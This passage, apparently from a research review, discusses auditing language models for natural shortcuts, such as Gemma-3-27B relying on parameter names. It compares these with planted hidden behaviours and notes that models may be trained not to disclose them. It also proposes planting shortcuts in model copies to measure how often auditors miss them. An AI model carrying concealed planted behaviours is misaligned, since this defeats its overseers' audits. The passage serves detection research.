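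Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested natural behaviours directly in *Would this change your answer?* An AI agent searched tens of thousands of prompts for unexpected responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, which makes this a natural shortcut.

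The researchers then gave another agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none of them improved the agent's predictions here. This was true for all three families of language model the agent used.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason. Narrow training often leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the current prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In a natural shortcut, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but their descriptions in words linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The comparison is imperfect because predicting the effect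 of a given edit is a different task from searching for an unknown fault, and the agent could not run its own experiments.

Some natural shortcuts are nevertheless easier to find than planted ones. An auditor can guess that a bird classifier relies on the background, but is unlikely to guess that a model has a planted preference for submarines. Models also usually haven't been trained not to disclose their natural shortcuts. But researchers tend to plant one strong cue that people can describe, while a natural shortcut may combine several weak ones, like the palm trees, carts and people that together produced the label "ox".

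An auditor should therefore not rely on a miss rate from a single benchmark. A better estimate would come from planting several shortcuts in copies of the model under audit, using different methods and strengths, and giving the same auditors both these copies and unaltered ones. This requires the model's weights or permission to fine-tune it, but not the original training data. The unaltered copies may contain natural shortcuts, so the auditors would have to test each alarm before counting it as false.
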